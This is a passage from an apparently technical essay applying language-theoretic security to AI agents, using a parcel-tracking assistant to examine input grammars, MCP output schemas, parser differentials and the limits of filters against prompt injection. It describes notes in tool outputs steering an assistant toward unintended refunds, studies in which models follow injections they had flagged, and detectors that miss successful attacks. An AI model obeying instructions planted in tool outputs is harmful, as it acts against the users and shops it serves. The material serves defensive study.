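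If the hostile note raises the probability from one in a million to one in twenty, the courier is plainly steering the agent. If the note raises it from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, the courier has some influence but is hardly programming the agent. The definition gives no threshold, and any choice of one is somewhat arbitrary. Steering also requires different notes to favour different actions, since a courier who can only make the agent behave erratically has caused a malfunction, not steered the agent.

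Paykin and colleagues' version has a related problem because it needs a source language to compare the agent's behaviour with. For the assistant, the source language would be one in which the model reads notes but never obeys them. Nobody has defined what a model would do under that rule, and Christodorescu and colleagues still list the right security principles for language models as an open question.

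Turning off the randomness would make the assistant's behaviour repeatable but no easier to analyse, because a small change to a note could still produce a very different result. The dispenser's programmer could make all ten weird states unreachable by correcting one check, but the assistant has no corresponding check. Its developer can retrain the model so that known hostile notes stop working, but cannot list the hostile notes that still work.

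## Minimal input languages and full recognition

Language-theoretic security, or langsec, asks developers to write a grammar that describes every input a program should accept, and to reject everything else. Developers can often write such a description, whereas nobody can list every hostile input. The LangSec workshop's organisers treat any program that processes input as an interpreter and the input as the program it runs. On this view, checking an input is a form of program verification, which is feasible only if the developer limits what an input may contain.

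*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets that limit using a classification of languages that Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s.

### Five classes of language

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. Chomsky's classes differ in how much memory a machine needs to tell whether a string belongs to a language. A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer.

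| Class | Example | Machine | Does a string belong? | Do two grammars define the same language? | Does one language contain another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regular | digits, any number of them | finite automaton | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| deterministic context-free | correctly nested brackets | deterministic pushdown automaton | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| context-free | palindromes, such as abba | pushdown automaton | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
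| context-sensitive | equal runs of a, b and c, such as aabbcc | linear-bounded automaton | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| recursively enumerable | programs that eventually halt | Turing machine | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Each class includes the ones above it. A finite automaton can check that a tracking number contains only digits, but it can't check that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. A pushdown automaton can, because it has a stack. It pushes a symbol for each opening bracket, and at each closing bracket it pops one and checks that the two match. Given [(]), it pushes twice and rejects the string at the third character, because a square bracket can't close a round one.

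A deterministic pushdown automaton never has more than one possible move. It can't recognize palindromes, because it would have to push the first half and compare it with the second, and nothing in the string marks the middle. A nondeterministic machine can guess the middle, and it accepts the string if any guess works.

A linear-bounded automaton can rewrite a tape as long as its input, which is enough to compare the lengths of three runs of letters. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape. It can identify a program that halts by running it, but it may run forever if the program doesn't halt. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith explain in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that theorists call such a machine a recogniser and reserve "decider" for one that always answers. Langsec needs deciders because a program that never finishes checking a message can't reject it.

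The earlier token dispenser example shows how a recogniser can keep a faulty program behaving as designed. The designer wants the balance to stay between 0 and 3. A finite automaton with one state for each balance, plus a state for rejection, accepts exactly the input sequences that keep the balance in that range. It would reject a deposit of one token followed by a withdrawal of two, which is how the attack began. If balances had no upper limit, the automaton would need a stack to count them.

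### Why equivalence becomes undecidable

Suppose two programs use different context-free grammars for the same messages, and a developer wants to know whether both grammars allow the same strings. A computer can test every string in order of length, and it will eventually find any string that only one grammar allows. If there is no such string, the search never ends, so the developer needs another way to confirm that the grammars are equivalent.

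No procedure can do this for all context-free grammars. The proof starts by writing any Turing machine's run on a given input as a string that lists its configurations in order, with every second one reversed. A bad record is any string that does not describe a complete, correct, halting run in this way. A pushdown automaton can recognise the bad records by guessing where the error lies, storing one configuration on its stack and comparing it with the next. Some context-free grammar therefore generates exactly the bad records.

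If the Turing machine never halts, every string is a bad record. A procedure that could tell whether any two context-free grammars generate the same strings could compare this grammar with one that generates every string, and so determine whether the machine halts. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for all machines.

The argument depends on the guess, which a deterministic automaton can't make. For deterministic context-free languages, Géraud Sénizergues found a formal system in which every true equivalence has a finite proof. A computer can search for a difference and for a proof at the same time, and one search must succeed. Momot, Bratus and colleagues cite this result in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* when they advise designers to keep input languages deterministic context-free or simpler, but they concede that developers could hardly verify real parsers this way.

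Sassaman and colleagues mistakenly equate deterministic grammars with unambiguous ones, which give each string only one structure. Palindromes have an unambiguous grammar but no deterministic automaton, so removing the ambiguity from a format does not necessarily make equivalence decidable.

A developer who puts a filter in front of an old program needs to check containment to prove that the filter passes only what the program can handle. A general procedure can check containment for regular languages but not for deterministic context-free languages, which is a good reason to use a regular language for data without nesting.

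### Keep the language as simple as the task allows

Sassaman and colleagues regard computing power as a kind of privilege. If a format requires a powerful parser, an attacker who finds a flaw in the parser may be able to use that power, so formats should require no more power than the task needs. The parser's code should likewise be no more powerful than the format requires, so a parser for a regular language should be a finite automaton, even if a more powerful program would also work.

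Momot and colleagues give the example of Elasticsearch, a search engine that let users include scripts written in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language, in their queries. The developers tried to remove dangerous scripts, but in 2015 users could still run commands on the server. Momot and colleagues argue that a small language designed only for queries would almost certainly have avoided the flaw, and they describe sandboxes for general-purpose languages as an endless source of escapes. The later escapes from n8n fit that description.

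A recogniser can also be too weak. Several tools for stopping SQL injection used finite automata to describe acceptable queries. The designers of one argued that the programs they had studied never built nested queries. Sassaman and colleagues examined the grammar of the PostgreSQL database and found four places where it allows nesting. They doubted that the tools would stop an attacker who deliberately exploited the difference between the automata and the full grammar.

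A simple grammar should also give each field only one meaning. In NTP, the protocol that computers use to set their clocks, one field identifies the cryptographic key a message uses. A flaw found in 2015 let a special value in that field exempt the message from authentication. The sender fills in the field, so any attacker could choose that value. Momot and colleagues recommend adding a separate field for each new function.

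### Recognise the whole input before acting on any of it

Suppose a program reads an order, reserves the stock and then finds that the delivery address is malformed. It has already changed its records because of a message it should have rejected. The designer must plan for every point where an order might fail, and any case they overlook may leave the program in a state they never intended.

Shotgun parsing scatters input validation through the code that processes the input. Each check may be sensible, but it is hard to tell what the program has already checked about its input at any given line. A two-page LangSec summary describes the alternative, in which a recogniser rejects invalid input and turns valid input into structured data, such as a tree or an object. The rest of the program can use only that data, not the raw input.

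For common formats, full recognition takes two steps. A standard parser might first check that a message is well-formed JSON, and a separate validator then checks that it is a well-formed order. The standard parser alone is rarely enough, because most programs accept a much smaller language than the format that carries it. Momot and colleagues want both steps to finish before any application code runs.

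Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL cryptography library, caused programs to act on invalid messages. One computer could send another a short message and ask for it back. The request stated the message's length, and faulty versions of OpenSSL used this number without checking it. If the stated length exceeded the real one, the reply continued into whatever came next in memory, which could include passwords and keys. A recogniser that compared the two lengths would have rejected the request.

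Momot and colleagues also reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that 35 (about 74%) would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided the errors in their taxonomy. They attribute 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input or failing to reject it.

Researchers who advocate langsec made these judgements in hindsight about a single library, but the judgements still suggest that better input handling would have prevented a large share of the flaws. Momot and colleagues did not attribute any of the 47 flaws to an input language above the deterministic context-free class, so the survey supports full recognition much better than it supports the limit on complexity.

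### Make every component read a message identically

A parser differential occurs when two components interpret the same bytes differently. In 2009, Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman reported more than 20 parser differentials in the software that handles web certificates. A certificate authority signs a certificate to confirm that a website's key belongs to a particular name, and a browser checks the certificate before it trusts the site.

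In one case, an attacker could request a certificate for a name made up of a well-known company's name, a special character, and a domain the attacker owned. The certificate authority's software read the whole name, and the authority signed it because the attacker owned the domain at the end. Some browsers treated the special character as the end of the name and read only the company's name, which let the attacker impersonate the company. The authority's software and the browsers followed different conventions for storing text, both of them common.

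A proof that both parsers accept the same strings wouldn't have prevented this, because both accepted the certificate. The parsers also have to extract the same values, which formal equivalence does not guarantee. Android had a similar flaw, in which one ZIP parser read the contents for the signature check and another read them for installation. An attacker could get the phone to verify one set of contents and install another. The repair eventually included using the same parser for both jobs.

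Using one parser is harder when different organisations write the components. Many websites place one server in front of another, and the two may interpret the boundaries between requests differently. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) treats this as two layers that recognise different languages on the same input. It also proves that exploitation requires more than this mismatch, so a parser differential warrants investigation but is not always a vulnerability.

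Such differences can appear even within one project. Python's pickle format, which many developers use to save machine-learning models, has three official implementations and no full specification. Applegate and Kellas generated pickle files from a grammar, compared how each implementation handled them, and reported 14 new discrepancies at the 2026 LangSec workshop. Four of these could help a malicious file get past security scanners, including those on Hugging Face's model-sharing site, because a scanner can miss an attack if it reads the file differently from the program that loads it.

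### Old formats and strict parsers

Langsec is easiest to apply to a new format, but most programs have to read old ones. *Parsing and Understanding in a Messy World* (2024) points out that real formats are messy and have many dialects. Some have become more complex. Sassaman and colleagues note that HTML5 combined with CSS, the language for styling web pages, is Turing-complete, whereas HTML4 was not.

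Even simple network messages can exceed the recommended limit. Many contain a length field, which holds the length of another field. If that length can be arbitrarily large, no context-free grammar can describe the format. In 2017, researchers introduced the calc-regular languages, partly to handle such fields without the full power of a context-sensitive grammar.

Lucas and colleagues observe that this problem is partly theoretical, because real length fields have a maximum, which makes most practical formats finite languages. If the parcel record gave the length of the courier's note before the note, a finite automaton could count down the remaining characters with 281 states, one for each number from 0 to 280. A 32-bit length field would require more than four billion states, so it makes more sense to write the count into the parser directly. Chomsky's classes are therefore only a rough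 guide to how hard a format is to handle safely.

LangSec recommends filtering old formats down to safe subsets. For example, a company might accept PDF files but reject any that contain scripts. This works well when the company can tell its suppliers what to send, but less well for a public service, whose users will have legitimate files outside the subset and expect them to open.

Strictness can also cut off programs that send slightly faulty messages. Jon Postel, an early designer of the internet, advised programmers to be liberal in what they accept, and this advice helped many independently written programs work together. Sassaman and colleagues argue that it also made parsing less consistent and therefore weakened security. If every receiver repairs faulty messages in its own way, an attacker can look for a message that two receivers repair differently.

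Momot and colleagues suggest that developers who need to support a faulty client should add its messages to the grammar. This makes the exception explicit, so reviewers can consider whether it is safe. The approach works well when there are few such clients. If there are hundreds, the grammar may become as complicated as the shotgun parser it replaced.

### The cost of checking

In 1973, J. Morris warned that a check at the start of every operation would often take more computation than the useful work. A program can avoid much of this computation by checking each input once, at its boundary. That can be fast enough for heavy use. Microsoft's EverParse generates parsers in C, along with proofs that they are secure. In a 2023 LangSec talk abstract, Tahina Ramananandro of Microsoft Research reports that code from EverParse parses every network packet that passes through Azure, Microsoft's cloud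 service.

A large program has many internal boundaries, however, and developers may not know which functions receive already-checked data. J. Peter Brady and Sean Smith of Dartmouth presented a method for this problem at the 2026 LangSec workshop. Provenance-aware parse insertion (PAPI) places parsers only where values change.

PAPI analyses a program's source code in two phases. It first finds which parameters each function modifies and which it passes on unchanged, then follows the values through the calls between functions. An unchanged value keeps the validation it had in the calling function, while a modified value counts as new and needs its own parser.

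Suppose a shop's program validates a delivery address, then passes it to a function that chooses a warehouse and then to one that prints a label. If neither function changes the address, one parser at the start is enough. If the label function joins the address to the customer's name, the combined text needs a new check. n8n's forms had a weak point for the same reason, because the program scanned the assembled page, which was a new value, for expressions without checking it again.

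Brady and Smith evaluated the method on two open-source programs, so it is too early to say how much checking it would save in other programs. An unchanged value may also need another check if a later function has stricter requirements. For example, a string that is valid as a customer's name may be unsafe as a file name.

Full recognition can also cause delay, because a program has to wait for the end of a message before it acts on the beginning. *Layer Order Semantics* distinguishes rules that a program can enforce as data arrives from rules that depend on later evidence. A program can reject a message as soon as a forbidden character arrives, but if validity depends on a checksum at the end, it must hold the whole message until it has verified the checksum. A server that forwards data immediately, to save time or memory, may pass on part of an invalid message before it can detect the error.

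### Valid input that does harm

In *Strings Considered Harmful* (;login:, 2018), the computer scientist Erik Poll objects that a parser can work correctly and still pass on an attack. Much langsec research tries to prevent parsing bugs, but some attacks rely on software correctly parsing input that nobody expected it to parse. In SQL injection, for instance, the database correctly parses a query that the application's developer never meant to send.

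Sassaman and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a query can be valid for a database in general but invalid for the database's role in a particular application. Their example is Dejector, a tool from 2005. A developer gives it a set of known good queries and PostgreSQL's grammar. It removes every grammar rule that those queries don't use and generates a recogniser from what remains. A query containing an ordinary customer number fits the smaller grammar. If the input string adds a new condition or command, it changes the structure of the query, and the recogniser rejects the query.

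Dejector uses PostgreSQL's grammar because a recogniser based on another version of SQL might parse a query differently from the database. But this makes the tool dependent on one version of the database's parser, and developers have to update the tool when that parser changes.

A grammar can also depend on who sent the input. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a recogniser for web requests that checks eleven security-related fields and enforces a request limit as one of its parsing rules, so a well-formed request can fail because its sender has already made too many. The proof covers only the recogniser, so whoever deploys it must also ensure that every request passes through it and that no unverified component can corrupt the data while the recogniser is reading it.

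These methods work when the developer can state what makes an input unacceptable and the recogniser has the information to check it. In Hardy's compiler story, the billing file's name was a valid file name. A recogniser could have rejected it only if it had information about which files the user was allowed to change, and capabilities supply that information more directly.

A recogniser cannot check whether a well-formed statement is true. If the carrier's software reports that a parcel is lost and 12 days late, both values belong to the language even if the parcel is in a depot. Momot and colleagues accept that a program may need further checks after parsing, such as verifying a signature. A signature could show that the record came from the carrier, but the shop would still have to trust the carrier to know where the parcel is.

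## Applying recognition to structured tool outputs

A grammar can specify exactly what a tracking record may contain, but the shop can't use it to check where a parcel really is. The tracking record suits a grammar because it is short and has no nesting.

### A grammar for the parcel record

Suppose the carrier agrees to send each record as JSON in one fixed layout. In the grammar below, words in capitals name rules, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and two names side by side mean that the second directly follows the first. All other text on the right side of a rule is literal, except in the NOTE and PLAIN rules, which are written in ordinary English.

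```
RECORD → {"status":"STATUS","days_late":DAYS,"note":"NOTE"}
STATUS → posted | moving | held | delivered | lost
DAYS   → DIGIT | TENS DIGIT | 60
TENS   → 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5
DIGIT  → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
NOTE   → between 0 and 280 of CHAR
CHAR   → PLAIN | \" | \\
PLAIN  → a space or any printable character except " and \
```

This is a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise it. The grammar allows no extra spaces and requires each field to appear exactly once, in this order. A recogniser reads a valid record as follows.

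| Text in the record | What the grammar allows there | What the recogniser does |
|---|---|---|
| `{"status":"` | only this text | continues |
| `delivered` | one of five words | stores the status |
| `","days_late":` | only this text | continues |
| `2` | a whole number from 0 to 60 | stores the number |
| `,"note":"` | only this text | continues |
| `Left with neighbour` | up to 280 characters | stores the note, which has 19 |
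| `"}` and the end of the input | only this text | accepts the record |

The rest of the scaffold receives nothing until the last step, when it gets an object with three values. The recogniser discards the original text because a later component that parsed it again might read it differently.

Suppose the next record is the same except that the parcel is 72 days late. The recogniser accepts the 7, which could be a complete number. The grammar allows only a comma after a 7, so the recogniser rejects the whole record when it reaches the 2.

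The customer gets no answer, even though the status was probably right. A more lenient program could keep the status and drop the number, but it would be guessing at what went wrong. Perhaps the parcel really is 72 days late, and the developer should raise the limit. Or perhaps the carrier has started reporting hours, and every recent record is misleading. (The grammar would miss a parcel that is 48 hours late, since 48 is also a valid number of days.)

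When the recogniser rejects a tool output, the scaffold still has to return a message to the model, and a fixed one such as "tracking is unavailable" is the safest choice. Many validators quote the faulty value in their error messages, so forwarding such a message would pass the rejected text to the model.

### The same rules in JSON Schema

JSON normally lets fields come in any order. To allow that here, the developer would need six versions of the first rule, and a record with ten fields would need 3,628,800. Developers usually let a standard JSON parser handle the order and check the resulting values with JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON data. The parcel record then looks like this.

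```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {"enum": ["posted", "moving", "held", "delivered", "lost"]},
    "days_late": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 60},
    "note": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 280}
  },
  "required": ["status", "days_late", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The line about additional properties matters most because, without it, the schema accepts any number of undeclared fields with any content, including a second free-text note that nobody has considered.

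JSON Schema can also limit the length of a list, require a string to match a regular expression, or make one field's rule depend on another field's value. For example, the shop could require that a parcel with the status "posted" is zero days late. The standard keywords can't do arithmetic across fields, such as checking that the prices on an invoice add up to its total.

Some JSON Schema keywords enforce less than they seem to. The regular expression in `pattern` can match anywhere in a string unless the developer anchors it at both ends, so a pattern meant for an eight-letter order code also accepts a long message that contains an eight-letter word. The `format` keyword, used for dates and email addresses, is only a label by default in the 2020-12 version, and many validators don't check it.

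A schema also differs from the grammar above because it describes values rather than text. A validator treats 2.0 as the integer 2 and does not check spacing or field order, so many different texts count as the same record. This is harmless as long as later components use the object that the validator checked.

### What MCP requires of servers and clients

In the current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, a tool can optionally declare an output schema. If it does, the server must return structured results that fit the schema. Clients "SHOULD" validate those results, which in internet standards is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, so a client that never checks an output can still comply with the protocol.

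The new revision of the Model Context Protocol allows structured results to be any JSON value, not just an object, and output schemas to use all of JSON Schema 2020-12. A tool could declare that its entire output is one of five words, which would be an excellent schema from a langsec point of view, but it could also declare a schema that accepts everything.

The documentation's example schema, for a weather tool, is fairly loose. It declares numbers for temperature and humidity and a string for the conditions. The string has no maximum length or list of permitted values, and the schema allows undeclared fields. A server could therefore include a page of instructions in its output and still satisfy the schema.

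An output schema also covers only part of what a server can send. To support older clients, a tool with structured results should repeat them as text, and the schema does not apply to that text. In one official example, the structured result is a list of two users, and the text is a sentence naming them. A server can also answer a call with a message requesting more input. Error messages arrive as text too, so the parcel tool also needs a small grammar for failures, perhaps with two codes, one for an unknown tracking number and one for a carrier that doesn't respond.

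### What reaches the model

Few tools declare an output schema. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected to 100 MCP servers chosen from GitHub by popularity. All 1,856 tools on these servers had an input schema, but only 234 (12.6%) had an output schema.

Popular servers may not be typical. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers and succeeded with 195. Afsar counted annotations, an optional field that labels a tool as, for example, read-only, but did not count output schemas. About 41% of the tools had annotations, compared with 18% in Shi and colleagues' sample. Output schemas could likewise be more common across the registry than among popular servers, but they would have to be several times more common before a client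 could rely on finding one.

Even a declared schema may have no effect on what the model reads. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of source code from June 2026, covers 22 popular servers. Eighteen of them send only text, three send structured results as well, and one declares schemas in its code but strips them out before clients can see them. A companion survey, also called *Structured Content vs Content*, covers 19 routes by which client software passes results to a model:

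- ten pass on only the text;
- four pass on the structured result and drop the text;
- five pass on both when both are present.

A client in the first group could validate every structured result without protecting the model, because the model reads the other copy. This is a simple parser differential in which the validator and the model receive different data. Neither survey counts how many clients validate results.

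In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) followed 18 tool results through four widely used frameworks and found 13 cases in which something a later program might need, such as a structured value or an error flag, changed or was no longer where that program would look for it. Google's framework passed all the main tests. These cases are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Patodiya wrote the results for the test instead of sampling real ones and judged them by strict requirements that many programs don't have.

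In one experiment, Patodiya tested whether a program that no longer has the structured result can recover it by parsing the text copy. Parsing recovered more values, but some were wrong, and some belonged to fields that the server had never sent.

According to Patodiya, MCP's maintainers acknowledge that server developers cannot know which form of a result the model will see. An open proposal would replace the two copies with outputs that client and server negotiate for each audience. Its proposers aimed for a December 2026 revision, but the project now schedules the next revision for March 2027.

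Without waiting for the protocol, a developer can have the scaffold validate the structured result, ignore the server's text, and write the text for the model from the checked values. For the parcel, that text might be "Status: delivered. Days late: 2." followed by the note. If the server declares no schema, the developer can write one, as the shop did.

Recognition works only if the server sends structured data. Of the 18 text-only servers, eight send JSON as text, which a scaffold can parse and check. The other ten send prose, markdown or similar renderings. Some of them start with well-structured data and flatten it before sending, so their developers could easily send the structured data instead. Tools that return documentation, though, are meant to return prose.

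### Parsing once

Tool calls travel in the opposite direction from tool outputs, but scaffolds handle both as JSON and check both against schemas. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) shows that when a guard and the program that runs a call parse it separately, the call the guard approves can differ from the one that runs.

They also collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 servers, the 100 most used in one public registry and six official examples. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level. Almost none stated which version of JSON Schema it used, so each component applied its own default.

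Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) gave different arguments or verdicts depending on which component handled the call. For 17 of these, some validators accepted the schema itself as valid and others rejected it. The rest declared default values, which some components fill in and others ignore. These differences can arise without an attacker, and many may never matter.

The survey covers argument schemas, so it does not show how strictly developers describe outputs. But not one of the thousands of schemas closed its top level, which suggests that developers rarely add restrictions when a schema language is permissive by default. Afsar's sample supports this. None of its 2,766 tools had a fatally malformed schema, so developers evidently know how to write valid schemas, even though they rarely write restrictive ones.

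Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that software parse each call once, keep only the fields in the approved schema, and give that object to both the guard and the program that runs the call. If the two run in separate processes, the guard should write the checked object out again in a form that can be read only one way, and seal it so nothing can alter it on the way. In their tests, this stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs and blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls. Strict validation did not help when the program that runs the call still parsed the original bytes.

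The study did not test tool outputs, but its reasoning also applies to them. In the parcel assistant, the validator and the template that produces the model's input should use the same object. If the template uses the carrier's original bytes instead, the validator has checked something the model never reads.

Their rule drops undeclared fields from the call, whereas strict langsec, as in the parcel grammar, rejects any record that contains one. If a carrier adds a harmless field, dropping it keeps the service running and the model never sees it. Rejecting the record makes the developer look at the new field, which may be better for a shop with one carrier and a contract, but a client that connects to hundreds of servers would break whenever one of them added a field.

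### Text that goes to the tools

The widest claim for langsec in this area is still the one that von Hippel and Miyazono made in 2025, that AI security is a langsec problem. They base it on two features of AI systems: structured outputs, where a model writes data in a prescribed format, and tool calls. (A model's structured outputs are unrelated to the structured results that MCP tools return.)

To show how common these features are, they asked Maitai, a company that hosts and routes models, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. They also surveyed five founders of start-ups backed by Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs, one had written a parser for them, and four had security concerns.

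Von Hippel and Miyazono rightly call the survey anecdotal, since it covered only five founders, all from one investor's network. The traffic figures are more useful, though they come from a single company and are now old. They show that a lot of software parses what models write, but not how many of the security problems come from that parsing.

The argument is strongest for the cases that von Hippel and Miyazono describe in detail. Developers tend to write parsers for model output piecemeal and run them inside the main application, where a flaw can do the most damage. If a model writes database queries, the application should accept only a small, safe part of the query language. Both cases concern text that the model has written, and standard langsec advice covers them.

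Von Hippel and Miyazono hardly discuss what tools return, beyond mentioning that software feeds the tool's response back to the model. Their closest example is an attack that hides characters in a configuration file, so that a person and a model read the same file differently. This attack involves text the model receives, but they propose no grammar for such text.

Their general claim also goes too far for tool calls. An assistant may refund the wrong customer by sending a well-formed request that the refund tool handles correctly. A policy that checks who owns the order would stop this, but it needs the shop's records as well as the text of the call. A fairer claim would be that langsec covers an important part of AI security.

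*ToFu* (2026), by Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, gives better evidence about the second half of their argument, which concerns what tools do with the requests they receive. Many tools' most important restrictions are written only in prose. For example, a schema might require only that an argument be a string, while the description requires the path of a file inside the user's workspace. The schema would then accept any path on the computer.

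Ananto and colleagues built a testing program, also called ToFu, that looks for tools that don't enforce such descriptions. A language model reads the description, selects suitable checks from a fixed set of 74, some of which always run, and helps write the first inputs. The program then calls the tool repeatedly with arguments that fit its schema and records, for example, which files the tool opens and whether it accepts values it should reject. Ordinary code determines whether a check has failed.

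They ran it on 273 MCP servers with 3,405 tools in total, although some of the tools could not be run. It raised 508 alarms, of which 103 were not vulnerabilities and 152 were duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affected 343 tools on 118 servers, so at least 43% of the servers had a tool that failed to enforce its documented inputs.

The largest group is 115 bugs in which tools copied unsafe text from their input into their output. The effect depends on what reads the output, since a web browser might run the text as code while a program that stores it in a file might do nothing. For an agent, these bugs mean that a tool result can contain text the tool's provider never wrote. Another 64 bugs involved access to files outside the permitted folder, and 58 let a caller write misleading entries into logs.

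The study tests tools directly and does not measure how often an outsider could get a model to send the harmful arguments. The researchers found at least one tool in 1,404 projects, but the 273 servers are only those they could run without special credentials or outside services. Still, MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, and a large share of these servers did not do so properly. A client has no good reason to assume that servers follow the parallel rule for outputs more carefully, which is a reason to check outputs on the client's side.

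### A message language with machine-checked limits

Every grammar so far has been fixed, but services change. When the carrier adds a status for parcels stuck in customs, the shop's recogniser will reject those records until a developer updates it. A language that could extend itself would avoid the delay, but it could grow into one that nobody can check.

O'Connor (2026) designed *CBCL*, a language for messages between agents, so that agents can extend it without leaving the deterministic context-free class. It starts with eight basic message types, such as telling, asking and replying. Agents can define new types in a "dialect" and send the definition as an ordinary message. Each definition is a template that expands into basic messages. A logistics dialect could define a short message for tracking a shipment that expands into a longer request to a tracking service.

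An agent installs a dialect only if it satisfies three invariants.

- **No recursion.** A template can't refer to itself, directly or through other templates, so every expansion ends.
- **Resource bounds.** Each dialect declares limits on nesting, size and checking time, which can't exceed 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second.
- **Core preservation.** No dialect can redefine the eight basic types.

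O'Connor proved 176 theorems about the design in Lean 4, which checks every step of a proof by computer. The theorems show that the parser always finishes and that it accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar. They also show that the language stays in its class however many dialects an agent installs, provided that each one passes the checks and no two have the same name. The proofs cover a formal model and a parser extracted from it. The faster Rust version, which developers would be more likely to use, has been tested against the extracted parser but not proved correct.

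Because of these limits, a dialect can't express some useful checks, such as adding up the lines of an invoice, verifying a checksum over other fields or confirming that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. Agents need ordinary code for these.

O'Connor's proofs are solid, but the comparison with MCP is less fair because it classifies MCP and CBCL by different standards. A table in the paper puts MCP in the most powerful class of language and CBCL in the deterministic context-free class. The MCP classification includes whatever the tools might do with a message, such as running code, while the CBCL classification covers only the parser and the template expander. An agent that received CBCL messages and had a tool for running code would belong in the same class as MCP under the standard applied to MCP.

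CBCL therefore shows that a message format can be both extensible and easy to parse safely, which is useful for connecting agents from different organisations. The parcel shop could use the same idea by letting the carrier propose new record types, which the scaffold would install only after checking them.

The proofs do not cover what a message means. O'Connor acknowledges that the language guarantees "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement", so two agents may parse a message identically and still disagree about what it commits them to. O'Connor also argues that CBCL addresses part of the problem behind prompt injection, because "an agent's parser never conflates instructions with data". That is true of the parser, but the grammar allows any sentence inside a quoted string. In one of the paper's first examples, a message uses such a string to tell an agent called Bob that a meeting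 is at 3pm. If Bob is a language model, it will process whatever sentence the string contains the same way it processes everything else in its context.

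## What a grammar can and cannot decide about free text

The parcel shop's grammar specifies the allowed length, characters and encoding of a courier's note. It accepts any note that meets those rules, including one that gives the assistant orders, because orders can use the same characters as a description of a parcel.

### Three properties of a note

A note may be well formed, contain an instruction, or cause a particular model to act, and it often has some of these properties without the others.

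| Note | Well formed? | Contains an instruction? | Causes the assistant to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left with neighbour" | yes | no | no |
| "Tell the customer to bring ID" | yes | yes | yes, as the shop would want |
| an order to issue a refund | yes | yes | depends on the model |
| a false statement that the depot has promised a refund | yes | no | depends on the model |
| 300 characters about a dented box | no | no | no, because the recogniser rejects it |

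A grammar can settle only questions that depend on the string alone. Whether the assistant should ignore an instruction in a note also depends on the task. For example, a depot should write "Tell the customer to bring ID" if the customer has to collect the parcel in person.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, tried to write down what counts as an injection. Their first rule covers instructions that take control of the agent away from the original task. The second exempts benign instructions that the task requires. If a user asks an agent to read an email from Alice, the developer can add a rule that exempts whatever Alice wrote. A separate language model applies the rules to the suspicious text, using the user's task and the agent's proposed action as context. These rules are clearer than most, but they are not a grammar, because the same sentence can be acceptable in one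 task and an injection in another, and a model has to decide what "benign" means.

Whether a note causes an action depends on the model, everything else in its context and, usually, chance. In one respect this is the easier question, because the developer can test it by giving the note to a copy of the assistant whose refund tool does nothing. The test gives an exact answer for that model, context and set of random choices. But the customer's next question changes the context, and a memory feature can carry the note into a session that nobody tested.

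Experiments confirm that finding an instruction and resisting it are different abilities. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models ordinary tasks on web pages that contained injections and, in a separate test, asked the same models whether each page contained one. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the other test.

A detector can be good at finding injected instructions but poor at finding the ones that succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods for detecting injections from a model's internal activity, and evaluated successful and failed attacks separately. On one of the two models tested, a method trained to distinguish injected text from clean text scored a failed attack above a harmless input 90% of the time, but a successful attack only 64% of the time. For another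 method, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, the figures were 69% for failed attacks and 95% for successful ones.

### Judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, such as a ban on certain words, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for committing a crime. It argues that no filter can enforce semantic rules perfectly in general. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

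1. The text that passes through a language model can include programs.
2. A semantic filter may have to reject programs because of what they do, as with malware.
3. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can make that judgement correctly for every program.
4. A perfect semantic filter would contain such a procedure, so it cannot exist.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle text of limited length. For example, the 95 printable characters of basic English text allow about 6 × 10⁵⁵³ possible parcel notes. Because that number is finite, a program could in principle check each note against a list of every forbidden one. The shop cannot do this in practice because nobody could write such a list and nobody has defined what belongs on it.

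A second result in the same paper does cover text of limited length. It assumes that harmful text stays harmful in any form its recipient can decode, and that the model can follow instructions for transforming text. Under these assumptions, a filter that has no information about what the recipient can decode must either forbid everything or permit everything. The result applies to a model's output, and Glukhov and colleagues do not claim an equivalent for its input.

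Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out exactly where the limit lies. Let B be the set of forbidden outputs, and call a guard exact if it blocks everything in B and passes everything else. If the model can produce any finite string, then

an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.

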